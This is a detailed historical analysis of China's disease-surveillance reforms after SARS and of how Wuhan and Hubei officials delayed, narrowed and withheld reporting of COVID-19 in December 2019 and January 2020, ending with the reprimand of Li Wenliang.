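The law requires public announcements to be accurate and "without delay" but sets no deadline, so the ministry could take as long as it judged reasonable. Hospitals, by contrast, had two hours to tell the county about an unexplained cluster. The ministry did become more open about routine matters. Xinhua's *China to publicize epidemic reports from 2004* (2003) reported that from 2004 the ministry would publish figures on notifiable diseases and issue health warnings when necessary.

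The 2004 law's penalties for local governments were also lighter than those in the 2003 Regulations. A government that concealed an outbreak was ordered to correct itself and was criticized in a notice sent to other offices. Its leaders faced personal sanctions only if the concealment had serious consequences, such as the spread of the disease, whereas under the 2003 Regulations concealment alone was enough for demotion.

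Before SARS, health authorities led the response to health emergencies but struggled to direct other parts of government, as Lv and colleagues explain. The Emergency Response Law of 2007 transferred their power over public warnings to local governments in all but the gravest emergencies. A city government could therefore decide on a warning, but the infectious-disease law reserved the announcement of an outbreak for the ministry and authorised provinces, so a mayor who preferred to wait could cite either law. The legislature did not thoroughly rewrite the infectious-disease law until 2025.

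### From a hospital form to an alert

Before 2004, hospitals mailed monthly totals to the county health department, which combined them and sent them up through the prefecture and province, according to *Surveillance systems for neglected tropical diseases*. Totals hide clusters, because 30 cases in one hospital ward look the same as 30 scattered across a county. The direct reporting system, which opened nationwide on 1 January 2004, records each patient separately.

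Lv and colleagues describe how cases enter the system, and Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems*, describe what happens afterwards, drawing on interviews with Chinese disease-control staff. For a known disease, the steps are roughly these:

1. A doctor diagnoses the disease by national criteria and gives the details to the hospital's public health office.
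2. The office enters the case online, within two hours for the most dangerous diseases and 24 hours for the rest.
3. The system notifies the disease-control centre of the county or district and stores the case in a national database, which China CDC and the ministry can read.
4. Software checks the new entry for signs of an outbreak and, if it finds any, sends a text message to the county centre.
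5. County staff check the signal, investigate if necessary and enter their conclusions.
6. Experts at China CDC discuss important signals at a daily meeting and send a report to the ministry.

The software in the fourth step, called CIDARS, has run nationwide since 2008. It covers 33 of the 39 diseases that hospitals must report by law, leaving out chronic ones. For rare and severe diseases, it raises an alarm in real time once cases reach a fixed number. For common ones such as dengue, it compares a county's cases over the past seven days with those from the previous five years.

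The automatic warning goes to the county by text message, so the first people to receive it work under the local government. Officials in Beijing can see the same data, but they have to notice the problem in the database or hear about it at the daily meeting. The software also cannot detect cases that nobody has entered.

Hospitals could lawfully leave a case out of the database. Lv and colleagues point out that the law punishes failure to report but not failure to use the online system. The ministry's technical standards of 2015 called for online reports of unknown infectious diseases within two hours, but were not legally binding. *Status and Challenges of Public Health Emergency Management in China* describes a separate duty to report such diseases by telephone or fax, also within two hours. A hospital could telephone the local disease-control centre, and China CDC would not learn of the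 case unless someone passed the report on.

### Pneumonia of unknown cause

Doctors have no test for a disease that nobody has identified, so in 2004 the ministry created a separate procedure for "pneumonia of unknown cause". Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, give the case definition. The patient must have:

- a fever above 38°C
- pneumonia visible on a chest image
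- a normal or low white-cell count, or a low count of lymphocytes (one type of white cell), early in the illness
- no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics

The doctor must also have found no other cause. The doctor then tells a supervisor, and if the supervisor agrees, the case goes to the department's director. The director decides whether to consult the hospital's expert committee, which usually includes specialists in respiratory medicine, radiology and infection control. If the committee decides to report the case, the local disease-control centre investigates and sends samples for bird-flu testing. Laboratories also test for SARS and MERS, a related coronavirus disease, if the patient is part of a cluster or has a relevant travel history.

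According to Vlieg and colleagues, a single registered case triggers a text alert. *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021) gives a higher threshold of more than five cases in one area. Vlieg and colleagues spoke to the people who ran the system, so their figure is probably right for the text alert, though Liu may be describing a separate rule for when investigators must visit.

This procedure requires the most approvals for the cases that most need to be reported quickly. A hospital can report measles on one doctor's diagnosis, but to report a possible new disease, the doctor has to wait for several days of antibiotics to fail and then persuade a supervisor, a director and a committee. The extra steps have a practical purpose, because the definition is so broad that Xiang and colleagues estimate full reporting would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year. But they also give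 hospital managers several chances to stop a report.

### How much faster reporting became

Reporting became much faster for diseases that doctors already knew. Before the network opened, a report took at least 24 days to reach China CDC, according to China Daily (2005). *Comparative evaluation of the diagnosis, reporting and investigation of malaria cases* found that hospitals and other institutions reported 86.1 percent of malaria cases within a day of diagnosis between 2005 and 2014, and more than 99 percent from 2011. By 2005, the central government had spent more than 120 million yuan, about $14 million, on strengthening the network.

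The system had wide coverage almost from the start. In 2005, 93 percent of hospitals at county level or above reported online, rising to 97.2 percent by 2014, according to *Epidemic characteristics, high-risk townships and space-time clusters of human brucellosis*. The rest mailed paper forms to their local disease-control centres. Among township health centres, 88 percent reported online at the end of 2011, according to Liu.

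The automated alerts also worked well for some diseases. They flagged all 30 dengue outbreaks in China between 2009 and 2012, according to *Public Health Crises In Comparison*. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, a review of such systems worldwide, reports a median detection time of three days. Ordinary reporting had missed some of these outbreaks. But according to *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms*, a review at the end of 2010 found many false alarms, and the alerts performed worst for diseases with many cases and few outbreaks.

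Estimates of the share of cases that hospitals failed to report differ widely. *How to select a proper early warning threshold* puts it below 0.8 percent nationally and describes monthly inspections by local disease-control staff. Xiang and colleagues cite evaluations from 2005 to 2015 that found between 4 and 23 percent. The higher range is more believable, because local staff have little reason to find fault with their own area's reporting.

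The malaria and dengue results are weak evidence of how the system would handle a new epidemic. Researchers measured malaria reporting times from the point of diagnosis, but a new disease may spread for weeks before anyone diagnoses it. Malaria and dengue also have established tests, and a local leader loses little by admitting to a few cases.

### H7N9 and the silent hospitals

H7N9, a bird-flu virus that began to infect people in eastern China in 2013, offers a closer comparison with SARS. The first known patient fell ill on 19 February, and China notified WHO 40 days later, on 31 March, compared with 87 days for SARS. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* cites research showing that the Chinese public thought the ministry more open, faster and better coordinated than it had been ten years earlier.

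The procedure for unknown pneumonia worked less well. Hospitals reported inconsistently at the start of the H7N9 outbreak, so health authorities let doctors report cases without the expert committee's approval. Doctors then reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years, according to Xiang and colleagues. Some of the increase must have come from doctors looking for H7N9, but its size suggests that the approval requirement had blocked many reports. Laboratories and investigators could not keep up, so the authorities restored the requirement, and reporting fell again.

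It is hard to tell whether politics slowed the H7N9 announcement. The NPC session that made Xi Jinping president began after the first illness and closed two weeks before the report to WHO, which resembles the pattern of 2003. But laboratories identified the virus only in the second half of March, so officials may have had nothing definite to announce during the session.

Xiang and colleagues then tested the unknown-pneumonia procedure directly. From 29 February to 29 May 2016, trained officers checked admissions every day at two large hospitals in Anhui province, in eastern China. Of 2,619 patients with acute respiratory infections, 335 met the definition of unknown pneumonia. The hospitals reported none of them to the national system. In 76 percent of interviews about these cases, the doctor did not know the system existed, and in 53 percent the doctor did not understand the definition.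 The last national training was in 2008.

One patient's case was nearly entered in the national system. The doctor, the supervisor, the director and the committee all agreed to act, and the hospital told the local disease-control centre and sent samples. The samples tested negative for influenza, and nobody entered the case, although it still met the definition. But doctors would expect a patient with a new virus to test negative for known ones.

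The 2016 test ran through that year's NPC session, and none of the reasons the researchers list for not reporting was political. Doctors might not have admitted a political reason to a surveillance officer, but ignorance explains most of the failures to report. At one hospital, none of the 37 doctors interviewed had heard of the system. A hospital's later failure to report during a political meeting therefore does not show that the meeting caused it.

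There is better evidence that the incentives to hold back bad news persisted. The government began judging local governments partly on their disease reporting, according to *Infectious Diseases, Urbanization and Climate Change*, but doctors still gained nothing directly from filing a report. Lv and colleagues argue that the reforms did not change how local leaders earned promotion, so they had much the same reasons to keep an outbreak quiet as in 2003.

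### The inspection and the rehearsal

Xi warned in January 2018 that China must guard against diseases like SARS, and the NPC's Standing Committee soon sent inspectors to eight provinces and regions to check how well officials were applying the infectious-disease law. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, describes the inspectors' frank report. They acknowledged progress but found weak local disease-control centres, unstable funding, outdated legal provisions and poor coordination between departments. These are mostly problems of funding and organisation. Yang's summary does not mention the pressure on local leaders to hide an outbreak, which more funding would not have removed.

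In July 2019 the National Health Commission held a national exercise simulating the arrival of a new coronavirus from abroad. Participants rehearsed reporting, testing, moving patients and informing the public. Before Wuhan hosted the Military World Games that year, Hubei ran its own exercises with a simulated imported case of MERS. Because an imported case does not embarrass local leaders, the exercises could test whether staff knew the procedure but not the hardest part of the problem, which was whether a city would report an outbreak of its own.

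In 2014 China told WHO that it met more than 91 percent of its capacity targets under the International Health Regulations. In spring 2019 Gao Fu, the director of China CDC, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again, because the surveillance network was so good.

### Reports to Beijing and warnings to the public

The Congressional-Executive Commission on China argued soon after SARS that the reforms were meant to bring more information to Beijing while keeping control of what the public heard. Its best evidence is that in May 2003, the same month the ministry ordered departments to report unknown diseases, several provincial and city governments threatened to prosecute internet users who "distorted facts" or "spread rumors" about SARS. In June, the authorities blocked an issue of Caijing that discussed the government's handling of the epidemic. In July, the Propaganda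 Department told at least one television station not to invite academics to discuss the subject.

The new rules support this reading. The 2003 Regulations gave citizens the right to report an official's failings to a higher government, but not to publish them. Article 52 let the police punish anyone who spread rumours that disrupted social order during an emergency. It did not define a rumour or protect people whose honest warnings turned out to be partly wrong. Under the 2007 law, citizens with information about an emergency were likewise supposed to take it to the local government or a designated institution. A doctor who followed these rules and got no response could complain to a higher office but had no clear right to warn the public.

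The reformers' priorities were still defensible, because officials needed a full count of cases, including those in army hospitals, to find and isolate patients. Newspapers could not have supplied that count. Rumours had also caused harm, such as the panic buying in Guangdong. Some official opinion also favoured telling the public more. China Daily (2003) argued in an August editorial that people needed to know what was happening to help control an epidemic, and asked the health ministry for specifics.

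But this defence assumes that Beijing could learn the truth from its own officials. In 2003 the truth came out partly through people outside the reporting chain, such as Jiang Yanyong. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* notes that without independent media or citizen watchdogs, the central government had little ability to find out what local officials left out. The online system was supposed to solve this by letting Beijing see each case directly, but it depended on hospitals that answered to local leaders. In December 2019 Wuhan's hospitals bypassed it, and Gao learned of the outbreak from social media.

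## Wuhan and Hubei, December 2019 to January 2020

Wuhan's hospitals reported the new pneumonia by telephone within days of recognising it in December 2019. Lv and colleagues describe how doctors told their hospitals' public health departments about the cases, and the hospitals then rang the local disease-control centres instead of using the direct reporting system. By the end of the month, the city's health officials knew they had an outbreak, but it did not appear in the database that Beijing could read.

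### Three days of hospital reports

Official accounts credit the first report to Zhang Jixian, head of respiratory medicine at the Hubei Provincial Hospital of Integrated Chinese and Western Medicine. Around 26 December, an elderly couple came to the hospital with fever and breathlessness. *Evaluating Incidence and Impact Estimates of the Coronavirus Outbreak from Wuhan* (He, Li and Dehner, 2020) reports that doctors also scanned the couple's son and found similar signs in his lungs. Zhang reported the family to her superiors on 27 December, and the hospital informed the disease-control centre of Jianghan district, where the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market stood. She later told state media that three relatives were unlikely to fall ill together "unless it is an infectious disease", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

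By 29 December the hospital had seven such patients. The four new ones worked at the market, but the family had no known connection to it. A vice-president of the hospital reported all seven to the city and provincial health commissions that day and asked them to start emergency procedures. Wuhan Central Hospital reported four more patients the same day, including a mother and son. Each hospital had now told the authorities about illness within a family, which can mean a disease is passing between people, although relatives may also have been exposed to the same source.

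Wuhan's disease-control centres had counted 25 cases by 30 December, in patients who fell ill from 12 December onwards, according to a leaked internal report described in The New York Times' *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed* (2020).

At least one small hospital had seen a warning sign earlier. Wu Jing and Wang Chen (2020), in *失去的机会，新冠疫情早期被忽视的小医院病例* ("A Lost Opportunity"), interviewed a doctor at Youfu Hospital, a mainly psychiatric hospital 200 metres from the market. The doctor recalled that on 12 December a stallholder came in with a dry cough but no fever, and said seven or eight workers at the next stall had had high fevers for days. The interview took place almost two months later, so hindsight may have influenced this account. Wu and Wang think investigators paid too little attention to doctors at small hospitals, and that this probably led to mistakes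 in the early diagnostic criteria.

Zhang heard nothing back from the government about her reports at the time. On 6 February, when the epidemic was a national emergency, Hubei's authorities announced a reward for her for being the first to report it, according to *Wuhan University alumni Zhang Jixian* (Fu, 2020).

### The notices of 30 December

At 3.10 p.m. on 30 December, the Wuhan health commission sent the city's hospitals an "urgent notice". It began by saying that cases of a pneumonia of unknown cause had "intermittently surfaced" at the Huanan market (translated in China Change's *The Regret of Wuhan*, 2020). Hospitals had to list all such patients from the past week and email the figures to the commission by 4 p.m. At 6.50 p.m. the commission sent a second notice about treating and tracking these patients, which also forbade any organisation or individual to release information about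 treatment without approval.

A later government investigation found that someone leaked the first notice online within 12 minutes and the second within ten. Chinese social media users spread both notices overnight, along with messages in which doctors, including Li Wenliang, warned colleagues about SARS.

The commission treated the matter as urgent, giving hospitals 50 minutes to reply, less than half the two hours that the 2003 Regulations allow for reporting an unexplained cluster. But the emails went only to recipients in the city. Gao Fu, the director of China CDC, found out from social media late that evening. The Congressional Research Service says that Wuhan alerted the national authorities on 31 December, but China CDC has avoided saying that Wuhan notified it, saying only that it "learned of" the outbreak.

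The business news outlet Yicai also acted on the leak. It called the commission's public hotline, confirmed that the notices were genuine and published a story at 10.16 a.m. on 31 December. The commission issued its first public statement at 1.38 p.m., reporting 27 cases, seven of them severe, and linking them to the market. It said that the disease was "preventable and controllable", that investigators had found no clear sign of spread between people, and that no medical staff had fallen ill. National Health Commission (NHC) officials have said that they ordered Wuhan to make this announcement. There is little to suggest that the city would have warned the public that day without the leak and the order from Beijing.

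### A case definition tied to the market

A joint team of provincial, city and district investigators had also finished its first report on 30 December. It defined cases as people whom hospitals had diagnosed with pneumonia since 1 December and who had been exposed to the market or were related to someone who had. *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China*, published by Oxford University Press, gives the wording, drawing on a book by University of Chicago political scientist Dali Yang. The definition was a reasonable first guess because most known patients had some link to the market, and SARS had probably reached people from animals on sale in Guangdong. But Zhang's family of three already fell outside the definition.

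In early January, a link to the market became a condition for reporting a patient. *白皮手册与绿皮手册* ("The White Handbook and the Green Handbook"), a China Youth Daily article by Yang Hai (2020), gives the full text of Wuhan's criteria. Hospital leaders read the criteria to department heads from a handbook with a white cover. At one hospital, leaders told staff to pass them on only in person, by telephone or by voice message.

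A patient had to show four clinical signs, nearly the same as those in the national definition of pneumonia of unknown cause. They included a fever of at least 38°C and no clear improvement after three days of antibiotics. Wuhan then required at least one of four links as well:

- working at the Huanan market as a trader or employee
- handling, selling or carrying goods there for more than three hours in the two weeks before falling ill
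- touching poultry or wild animals there, or watching them from within a metre, in the same two weeks
- living, studying or sharing a hospital ward with someone who already met the case definition, or caring for such a person without effective protection

The last link often missed people infected by a relative, though it seems designed to include them. In a hypothetical case, a stallholder at the market catches the virus but has only a dry cough, and infects a friend who has never been there. The friend becomes seriously ill and infects her daughter, who lives with her.

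| Person | Four clinical signs? | Link to the market? | Contact with a counted case? | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stallholder | No, because there is no fever | Yes | No | No |
| Friend | Yes | No | No, because the stallholder does not count | No |
| Daughter | Yes | No | No, because her mother does not count | No |

The daughter caught the disease at home, but she could qualify as a case only if her mother already had. Otherwise, a nurse who fell ill after treating the daughter would not count either. All three could have counted if the mother had worked at the market. The criteria left out many patients who could have shown that the virus was spreading between people away from the market. A member of an expert team from Beijing told Yang Hai that all the family clusters they knew of in Wuhan had a link to the market, which is why they thought the virus spread between people only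 to a limited extent.

On 3 January, staff at Zhongnan Hospital, one of Wuhan's large teaching hospitals, identified a SARS-like coronavirus in three members of one family, none of whom had been to the market. At another hospital, an intensive-care director filled more than ten isolation beds in under three days and reported every patient to the hospital's managers. None met the criteria, because some had no link to the market, some had fevers below 38°C and others had not had the required antibiotics. One of the hospital's leaders reprimanded the director for reporting too many cases. When the hospital was later able to test for the virus, more than 60 percent of these patients tested positive.

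The definition also affected who was isolated. From 4 January, the city allowed only patients who had been exposed to the market to move to Jinyintan Hospital, its infectious-disease hospital. People with the same symptoms but no such exposure stayed in general hospitals among other patients. At Youfu Hospital, staff and inpatients caught the disease in early January, but the hospital did not report them because they had no link to the market.

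It is less certain who decided on the criteria. The first team of national experts and their colleagues in Hubei wrote a different set around 3 January, which appeared in a handbook with a green cover. Under those rules, the four clinical signs were enough, and a patient who had been to the market or met a similar patient did not have to wait for antibiotics to fail. The friend and her daughter would both have counted. The two handbooks have the same table of contents except for the extra criteria in the white one. A member of the national team said that Wuhan had added those criteria and that the NHC did not know about them at first. The Wuhan commission did not reply to Yang Hai's questions, and three doctors in the city said they had never seen the green handbook.

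Dali Yang said in an interview with Peaple (*Dali Yang*, 2024) that some of the leading experts had themselves wanted a narrow definition, because it was flu season and a broad one would mean too many tests. Hubei did have about 20 times as many flu cases in the first week of December as a year earlier, according to leaked files from the provincial disease-control centre reported in CNN's *The Wuhan files* (2020). The national experts also had a reason to distance themselves from criteria that had failed so badly. The handbooks are good evidence that Wuhan made the rules stricter, but the visiting experts may have found a market-based definition more acceptable than they later admitted.

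### How officials bypassed the direct reporting system

Even a patient who met the criteria did not go straight into the national database. According to a leaked report by Wuhan Central Hospital, city and provincial health authorities had to confirm each case. The report also says that on 3 January an official from a district disease-control centre told the hospital doctor in charge of reporting that "we should report only after superiors had notified us". Hospital staff told reporters that an order to report cautiously had become an effort not to report at all.

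Wuhan entered some of its first cases in the direct reporting system on 3 January. *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, by Huang, notes that China CDC officials say the city reported cases online until 10 January. Feng Zijian, a deputy director of China CDC, said that the city's health commission had "not activated that expeditiously" the system, according to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020). This was fairly blunt for an official whose agency depends on local cooperation.

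On 9 January Zhongnan Hospital followed the procedure created after SARS and entered two cases itself. The system confirmed receipt, but the cases then disappeared from the database. Huang, relying on a report in the Chinese magazine Caixin, writes that the provincial health authorities deleted them. The chronology based on Dali Yang's book records the disappearance but not who was responsible.

Three days later, on 12 January, the Hubei health commission ordered hospitals not to report a case of unexplained pneumonia until city and provincial experts had both confirmed it and the commission had approved it. During the H7N9 outbreak of 2013, by contrast, health authorities had let doctors report cases without an expert committee's approval. According to Huang, direct reporting stopped on 10 January and did not resume until 24 January, the day after the Wuhan lockdown began.

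Some of the delay had more mundane causes. An audit in the leaked provincial files reported that the online system was slow to log into, and another document described disease-control staff "passively" completing the tasks their superiors gave them. In the early months of the epidemic, an average of 23.3 days passed between a patient's first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. But the slow system doesn't explain the extra approvals, which the province decided to require.

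Provincial leaders also received warnings outside the system. Zhongnan Hospital sent them three reports saying that the illness was highly infectious, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Japan Times. The hospital's president, Wang Xinghuan, sent officials a timeline of how SARS had grown from a cover-up into a crisis. The reporting rules therefore kept information from Beijing more effectively than from Hubei's leaders.

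### The case count and the two sessions

The table sets the city's announcements, as the Congressional Research Service, Huang and The New York Times record them, against the political calendar.

| Date | What the Wuhan health commission announced | Political meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 27 cases, seven of them severe | None |
| 5 January | 59 suspected cases | City sessions open the next day |
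| 6 to 10 January | No updates | City sessions |
| 11 January | 41 confirmed cases and one death | Provincial sessions open |
| 12 to 16 January | No new cases; a second death, late on 16 January | Provincial sessions |
| 17 January | No update | Provincial sessions close |
| 18 January | Four new cases, making 45 | None |
| 19 January | 17 new cases, making 62 | None |
| 20 January | 136 new cases, making 198 | None |

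The gaps in reporting closely match the meeting dates. The commission published nothing during the city sessions and no new cases during the provincial ones. Early on 18 January, it announced four new cases for 16 January, when delegates were still meeting. However, national diagnostic criteria replaced Wuhan's on 16 January, and test kits became available to Hubei the same day, so the count might have begun to rise then even without any meeting.

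The earlier figure of 59 counted patients with unexplained viral pneumonia, while the 41 counted those in whom a laboratory had found the new virus, so the fall did not show that the outbreak was shrinking. But the commission added that investigators had found no newly infected patients since 3 January and no clear evidence of spread between people, and a reader would naturally have concluded that the outbreak was ending.

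Liu interviewed a Wuhan doctor, identified by a pseudonym, who attended a meeting at the city health commission on the night of 10 January with provincial officials and the second team of national experts. The doctor said the city presented 41 confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected ones that laboratories had not yet tested. The experts wanted the city to announce both figures and isolate the suspected patients. The next day, the city announced only the 41 confirmed cases. This account is one person's memory from a year later. If it is accurate, the officials at the meeting knew that the published figure left out most of the patients they suspected of having the disease.

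Hospital staff could see that the count was wrong. Caixin's *How Wuhan Lost the Fight to Contain the Coronavirus* (2020) reports a radiologist's account of finding 50 patients with infected lungs on 15 January, when the official total for the whole city was still 41. At one of the hospitals Yang Hai describes, 102 people with fever came in on 4 January, several times the usual number, and 261 people came to the emergency department on 15 January. Many of these people probably had flu, so the figures indicate pressure on hospitals rather than the number of COVID-19 cases.

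Later estimates are far above the announced totals. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated from a mathematical model that 1,723 people in Wuhan had developed symptoms by 12 January, about 42 times the official count. The comparison is a little unfair to the city, since many of these people may never have gone to a hospital, and officials may not have known about them. China CDC's figures avoid that problem because they cover patients whom doctors eventually diagnosed. In February the centre found that 104 people across mainland China had fallen ill by 31 December, of whom 15 died. A graph in the leaked provincial files seems to show about 200 cases in Hubei for 2019, though CNN found no explanation of how officials had counted them.

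Estimates for late January vary more. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* (Shangguan, Wang and Sun, 2020) cites a model that put infections in Wuhan at 75,815 by 25 January. He et al. estimate 239,875 for 23 January, when the official total was 495. Their figure is about three times as high for a date two days earlier, and it includes people still in the incubation period, who make up about 62 percent of it. It also depends on an assumed start date of 1 December and on how fast confirmed cases rose before 9 January. Imperial College's estimate is a better guide to how many cases the city was missing during the sessions.

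### Infections among medical staff

When doctors and nurses catch a disease from their patients, it is spreading between people. On 11 January the Wuhan commission said that no medical staff had caught the new disease. By then Li Yunhua, a radiologist at Zhang Jixian's hospital, had seen infected lungs in a 6 January scan of a respiratory doctor there who had never been to the market. The hospital publicised neither this case nor another that followed by 11 January, and held an internal meeting about keeping the news out of the media. Zhongnan Hospital had its first infected physician on 8 January.

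Doctors at several hospitals told Caixin that nobody was allowed to disclose the test results of medical staff. Staff who tested positive were told by telephone. Managers at Li's hospital would not even give staff their own lung scans. Caixin could not establish who had given the order. It probably came from above the hospitals, because several had the same rule, although each could also have imposed it to protect its own reputation.

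The largest known cluster began with a 69-year-old patient at Wuhan Union Hospital who had brain surgery on 7 January and developed a fever four days later. The patient infected 14 staff. A study of the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan later found that seven health workers had fallen ill between 1 and 11 January, and eight more by 22 January. Feng, one of the study's contributors, said that China CDC received these data only on 23 January. The study therefore shows that the statement of 11 January was false, but it does not show that the commission knew about all seven cases at the time.

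The visiting experts did not get this information either. Official figures given to the second national team, which was in Wuhan from 8 to 16 January, left out infected staff. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who visited on 9 January, recalled local officials saying that the illness was much like seasonal flu and that none of hundreds of close contacts had caught it. When members of a national team asked the local health commission to report truthfully, its leaders replied, "Do you suspect that I am concealing the report?"

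A third team, led by the SARS specialist Zhong Nanshan, met Hubei's governor and other officials on 19 January. According to a book written with Zhong's cooperation, Zeng told them it was their "last chance to tell the truth", and an official then admitted that about 15 staff at Union Hospital had probably caught the disease. The book portrays Zhong as a hero, so its dialogue may have been tidied up. But the admission is consistent with the announcements that followed. On the evening of 20 January, Zhong said on television that the virus spread between people, and the next day the Wuhan commission confirmed that 15 medical workers were infected.

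The silence put other staff in danger. An emergency-department director who caught the disease himself told Yang Hai that his team wore ordinary surgical masks in early January because the official count was not rising and nobody had told them that the hospital had any patients with the disease. By 11 February, 1,103 health workers in Wuhan and another 400 elsewhere in Hubei had confirmed infections.

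### The banquet of 18 January

On 18 January, the day the city announced its first new cases in two weeks, about 40,000 families took part in a Lunar New Year banquet in Baibuting, a large residential district of Wuhan. (Caixin gives the date as 19 January, but most sources give 18 January.) Families brought home-cooked dishes to share, as they had every year for two decades. According to He and colleagues, nobody wore a mask. Three days earlier, some organisers had asked to cancel the event, but the authorities refused.

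Lv and colleagues attribute the refusal to the banquet's value to officials as a showcase for social stability. Baibuting had won a national award as a model community in 2001. The city also wanted holiday visitors, so its tourism bureau launched a Spring Festival campaign and gave away tickets to attractions, although the head of the NHC had reportedly advised limits on large gatherings. The provincial sessions had closed the day before the banquet, so the pressure to keep up appearances continued after they ended. On 21 January, after Zhong's announcement, Hubei's leaders attended a holiday gala.

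Shangguan and colleagues call the banquet the most serious infectious event in Wuhan. They do not say how many people caught the virus there, and the city's crowded hospitals and shopping centres may have spread it as much. Without a public warning, families had little reason to stay at home. Around five million people, many of them travelling for the holiday, had left Wuhan before the authorities closed the city at 10 a.m. on 23 January.

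### The local defence

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, admitted in late January that the city had not disclosed information in time. But he said in a televised interview that the infectious-disease law prevented Wuhan from releasing information without permission from higher authorities. He also offered to resign over the lockdown.

Zhou's argument had some merit, because Article 38 of the law gave cities no role in announcing an outbreak. National authorities had approved the city's statement of 31 December. The Congressional Research Service concluded in May 2020 that it was still unclear who had decided to withhold information in the early weeks, so the central government may share the blame for what Wuhan did not disclose.

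But Zhou's defence that he lacked permission to speak applies only to the failure to warn the public. The law did not require hospitals to leave out patients who had never been to the market, and the 2003 Regulations required local authorities to report to higher authorities within hours. The city also did not have to announce that no medical staff were ill. Zhou could even have cited the Emergency Response Law of 2007, which left most public warnings to local governments, as a reason to speak.

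Others have defended the local officials by pointing to how little anyone knew. An inspection of laboratories on 10 January found that the SARS test kits in use often gave false negatives. Shao Yiming, a virologist at China CDC, thought Wuhan's leaders expected the outbreak to fade, as small bird-flu outbreaks usually do. CNN found no evidence of deliberate concealment in the leaked files, although these came from the provincial disease-control centre, not the health commissions or Party offices that made the decisions. An essay in China Leadership Monitor likewise finds no clear proof that officials covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious.

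Officials could sincerely have believed that the disease would fade and still have withheld facts that suggested otherwise. The evidence that they withheld facts is strong, and includes written criteria, extra approvals and orders not to disclose infections among staff. There is much less evidence about what the leaders believed. By 19 January, at least, both levels of government seemed to expect trouble. The local authorities said that they had done a good job under the NHC's leadership, and the NHC said that the main responsibility was local.

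### The dismissals of February 2020

On 31 January Wuhan's Party secretary, Ma Guoqiang, said he felt "guilt, shame, and self-reproach" for not acting sooner. The Party removed him two weeks later, along with three provincial officials.

| Post | Official | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Party secretary, Hubei health commission | Zhang Jin | Removed on 11 February |
| Director, Hubei health commission | Liu Yingzi | Removed on 11 February |
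| Party secretary of Hubei | Jiang Chaoliang | Removed on 13 February |
| Party secretary of Wuhan | Ma Guoqiang | Removed on 13 February |
| Governor of Hubei | Wang Xiaodong | Still in office in May 2020 |
| Mayor of Wuhan | Zhou Xianwang | Still in office in May 2020 |
| Head of the Wuhan health commission | Zhang Hongxing | Still in office in May 2020 |

Between the two rounds of dismissals, Hubei changed its case definition again. From 12 February it counted patients whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms and lung scans, without a positive laboratory test. The province added 14,840 cases in one day, 13,332 of them in the new category. Officials had already been tracking such patients privately. On 10 February an internal provincial report listed 5,918 new cases in Hubei, including suspected ones, while the public figure for the whole country was 2,478. Internal and public figures therefore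 still differed more than three weeks after the January sessions ended.

The Party punished more senior officials in Hubei than it had in Beijing in 2003, when the mayor lost his post but the Party secretary kept his. It was more lenient with national officials. The health minister had lost his post over SARS, but no NHC leader lost one over Wuhan. Huang takes this as a sign that local officials were largely responsible for the early failures. The China Leadership Monitor essay describes an apparent attempt to deflect blame from the top. The dismissals are poor evidence for Huang's view, because the central leaders who chose whom to punish had an interest in avoiding blame themselves. The punishments also did not closely match officials' conduct, since the head of the city commission that had published the frozen count kept his job.

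## The reprimand of Li Wenliang

Six weeks before the Party removed the leaders of Hubei's health commission, Wuhan's police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours about the new pneumonia. Li Wenliang, a 34-year-old ophthalmologist at Wuhan Central Hospital, is the doctor most often associated with that announcement. He signed a police reprimand two days later, and many accounts merge the two events.

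### A circled test report

On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, the head of the hospital's emergency department, received a laboratory report on a patient with unexplained pneumonia. She circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red and told her superiors. When a former medical school classmate asked about the case, she sent a photograph of the report, which reached doctors across Wuhan that night, according to ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*, a partial translation of an interview she later gave to the Chinese magazine People.

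Li heard the news from a colleague at about 5.30 p.m. At 5.43 p.m. he passed it on to some 150 former classmates in a group on the messaging app WeChat. Xinhua (2020) published the full text of the later government inquiry, which lists his posts. He wrote that doctors had confirmed seven cases of SARS from the Huanan market and that the patients were in isolation at his hospital. He attached an image of the test result and an 11-second video of a lung scan. At 6.42 p.m. he added that the infection was definitely a coronavirus but its type was still uncertain, and told his classmates to warn their families but not to spread the news further.

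Li incorrectly called the disease SARS and had not checked the claim before forwarding it. But the test result he attached named the SARS coronavirus with "high confidence", and his second message was close to the truth. The Wuhan health commission's first public statement, issued the next afternoon, did not mention a coronavirus. Most importantly for his classmates, many of whom were treating patients, Li was right that they needed to protect themselves.

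Li asked for discretion 59 minutes after the first message. In an interview on 30 January, published in Caixin's *Whistleblower Doctor Who Died Fighting Coronavirus* (2020), he said that someone in the group had taken screenshots, and that most of those that spread online left out the correction. The health commission's notice banning the release of information about treatment went out eight minutes after his last message, so he had not defied it.

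### Questioning by the hospital

The health commission held a meeting at about 1.30 a.m. on 31 December, and the hospital called Li in to explain himself. In the morning, the hospital's disciplinary officials asked him where he had got the information and whether he realised he had made a mistake. They told him to write a statement reflecting on what he had done. The New York Times, which obtained the text for a 2022 investigation, describes it as a letter of apology. The government inquiry found that the hospital took no further action against him. Li denied a rumour that he had lost his medical licence.

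Li told Caixin he had expected trouble because the information was sensitive and the city was holding its annual meeting of legislators. The city sessions opened on 6 January, a week after his messages, so he was either misremembering the dates or counting the run-up as sensitive too. His remark shows that a doctor with no political role thought a meeting made it riskier to speak, but not why the hospital or the police acted. He did not say that any official had mentioned the meeting to him.

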